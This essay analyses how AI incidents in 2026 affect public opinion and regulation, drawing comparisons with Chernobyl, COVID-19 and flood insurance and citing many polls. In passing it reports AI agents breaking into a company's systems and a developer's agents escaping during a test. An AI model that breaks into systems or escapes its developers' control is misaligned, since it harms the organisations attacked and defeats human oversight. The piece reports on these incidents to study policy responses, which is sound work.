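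In late September, six AI companies agreed to voluntary safety principles that included independent auditors. CNA reports that the agreement has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. The earlier cases would lead us to expect this, since governments quickly adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents but have spent years arguing over the costly parts of the pandemic treaty. It was still too early to conclude that no binding law would follow. Only two and a half months had passed since the Hugging Face disclosure, and Germany took almost four months after Fukushima to pass its nuclear exit law.

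Another view is that an incident works as a warning only if people already understand the danger, so the risk has to be explained in years without incidents. Otherwise, on this view, people will see AI agents breaking into a company as ordinary hacking and demand better passwords. The history of the ozone treaty supports this view, because scientists had explained the danger for over a decade before they discovered the Antarctic ozone hole.

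Chernobyl is evidence against it, because the accident's effect on attitudes lasted longer where many people had been undecided beforehand. The Engagious result also suggests that voters can support safety policies without accepting the argument about catastrophe.

People's prior understanding of AI may matter more for which protections they want. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own, although the summer's best-known incident was of the second kind. In the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 33% saw a high risk of it causing human extinction. Neither question has results from before July, so the incidents may not have caused these answers. But voters who mainly fear criminals using AI will probably ask for stricter checks on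 users, which would do little to stop a developer's own agents from escaping during a test.

The objection to all these comparisons is that past disasters mostly threatened people other than the politicians deciding how to respond, as when senators who didn't expect to drown voted on flood defences for Louisiana. A politician who believed that AI might kill everyone would also fear for themselves and their family, so the feeble response to many past disasters may be a poor guide to how governments would respond to AI.

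The anthrax letters support this objection. Two of them went to US senators, and Congress passed its bioterrorism bill within months. But the letters came just after September 11, when Congress was willing to fund almost anything that looked like protection from terrorism.

COVID-19 is a harder case for the objection. It put the British prime minister in intensive care and the American president in hospital, but governments still took years to negotiate the pandemic treaty. The Cuban missile crisis falls in between. Nuclear war would have killed both leaders' families, and in 1963 the American and Soviet governments set up a hotline and banned all but underground nuclear tests, though both kept adding warheads.

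Leaders also respond to personal danger only if they believe in it. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and a president who thinks that has no more reason to act on a danger to himself than on a danger to others. The objection is therefore strongest for an incident clear enough to convince even sceptical leaders, which the break-ins of 2026 plainly were not.

### Repeated incidents, hidden harm and daily use

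AI incidents are far more frequent than reactor accidents. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that by mid-October, the AI Incident Database had recorded more than 260 cases in 2026 of AI causing or nearly causing harm, almost one a day. The harms vary widely, and most of the cases received far less attention than the Hugging Face break-in.

Frequent incidents could keep concern high even if the effect of each one fades. Suppose every widely reported incident raises worry by 3 points, and that increase halves every three weeks. With one incident every six weeks, worry would eventually move between 1 and 4 points above the baseline. With one a week, it would stay between about 11 and 15 points above it. In a yearly poll this would look like a lasting shift, but it would vanish within a few months if the incidents stopped.

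The calculation assumes that people react as strongly to the tenth incident as to the first, but their reactions probably weaken. During COVID-19, when waves came every few months, worry in England followed infections less closely with each wave. American homeowners' purchases of flood insurance did rise by about as much after a repeat flood as after an earlier one, but floods in one town are usually years apart. AI incidents are even closer together than COVID-19 waves were, so COVID-19 is probably the better guide. Fear of AI getting out of control also stayed roughly the same, which suggests that worry hadn't been building up from one incident to the next by October.

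The break-ins did little harm, and that harm was hard to see. People can see flood damage for themselves, but they know about the agents mainly from company disclosures. Companies have a reason to play down the dangers of their own products, so the fact that several AI companies have called for a slowdown should make their warnings more credible. However, 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of those companies, according to a Quinnipiac University poll, and some may suspect that the warnings are meant to advertise a powerful product or to bring in rules that hurt smaller rivals.

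The clearest difference between AI and nuclear power is that most people use AI themselves. In the Annenberg summer survey, 79% of Americans said they had used it in the past month. Half of the respondents in the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll thought AI was good for them personally, even though 57% thought it was bad for society. AI's everyday usefulness could make people forgive incidents sooner, much as the benefits of nuclear power helped sustain support for it.

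In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to affect the country badly, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. This is consistent with the idea that using AI makes people calmer about it, but doesn't prove it, because people who dislike AI may simply avoid it. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share of non-users rose from 16% to 21%, and non-users became more negative. Both changes could have come from critics giving up AI.

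Fear of extinction has also followed a different pattern. In an earlier YouGov poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never did. Frequent users at the time may have been enthusiasts who had read more about the risks. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall.

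People who keep using AI may also become stricter about its safety. Among people living near the Tianwan nuclear plant in China, acceptance of nuclear power partly recovered in the three years after Fukushima, but tolerance of serious incidents fell. In the Annenberg summer survey, 63% of heavy AI users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, not far below the 71% of non-users.
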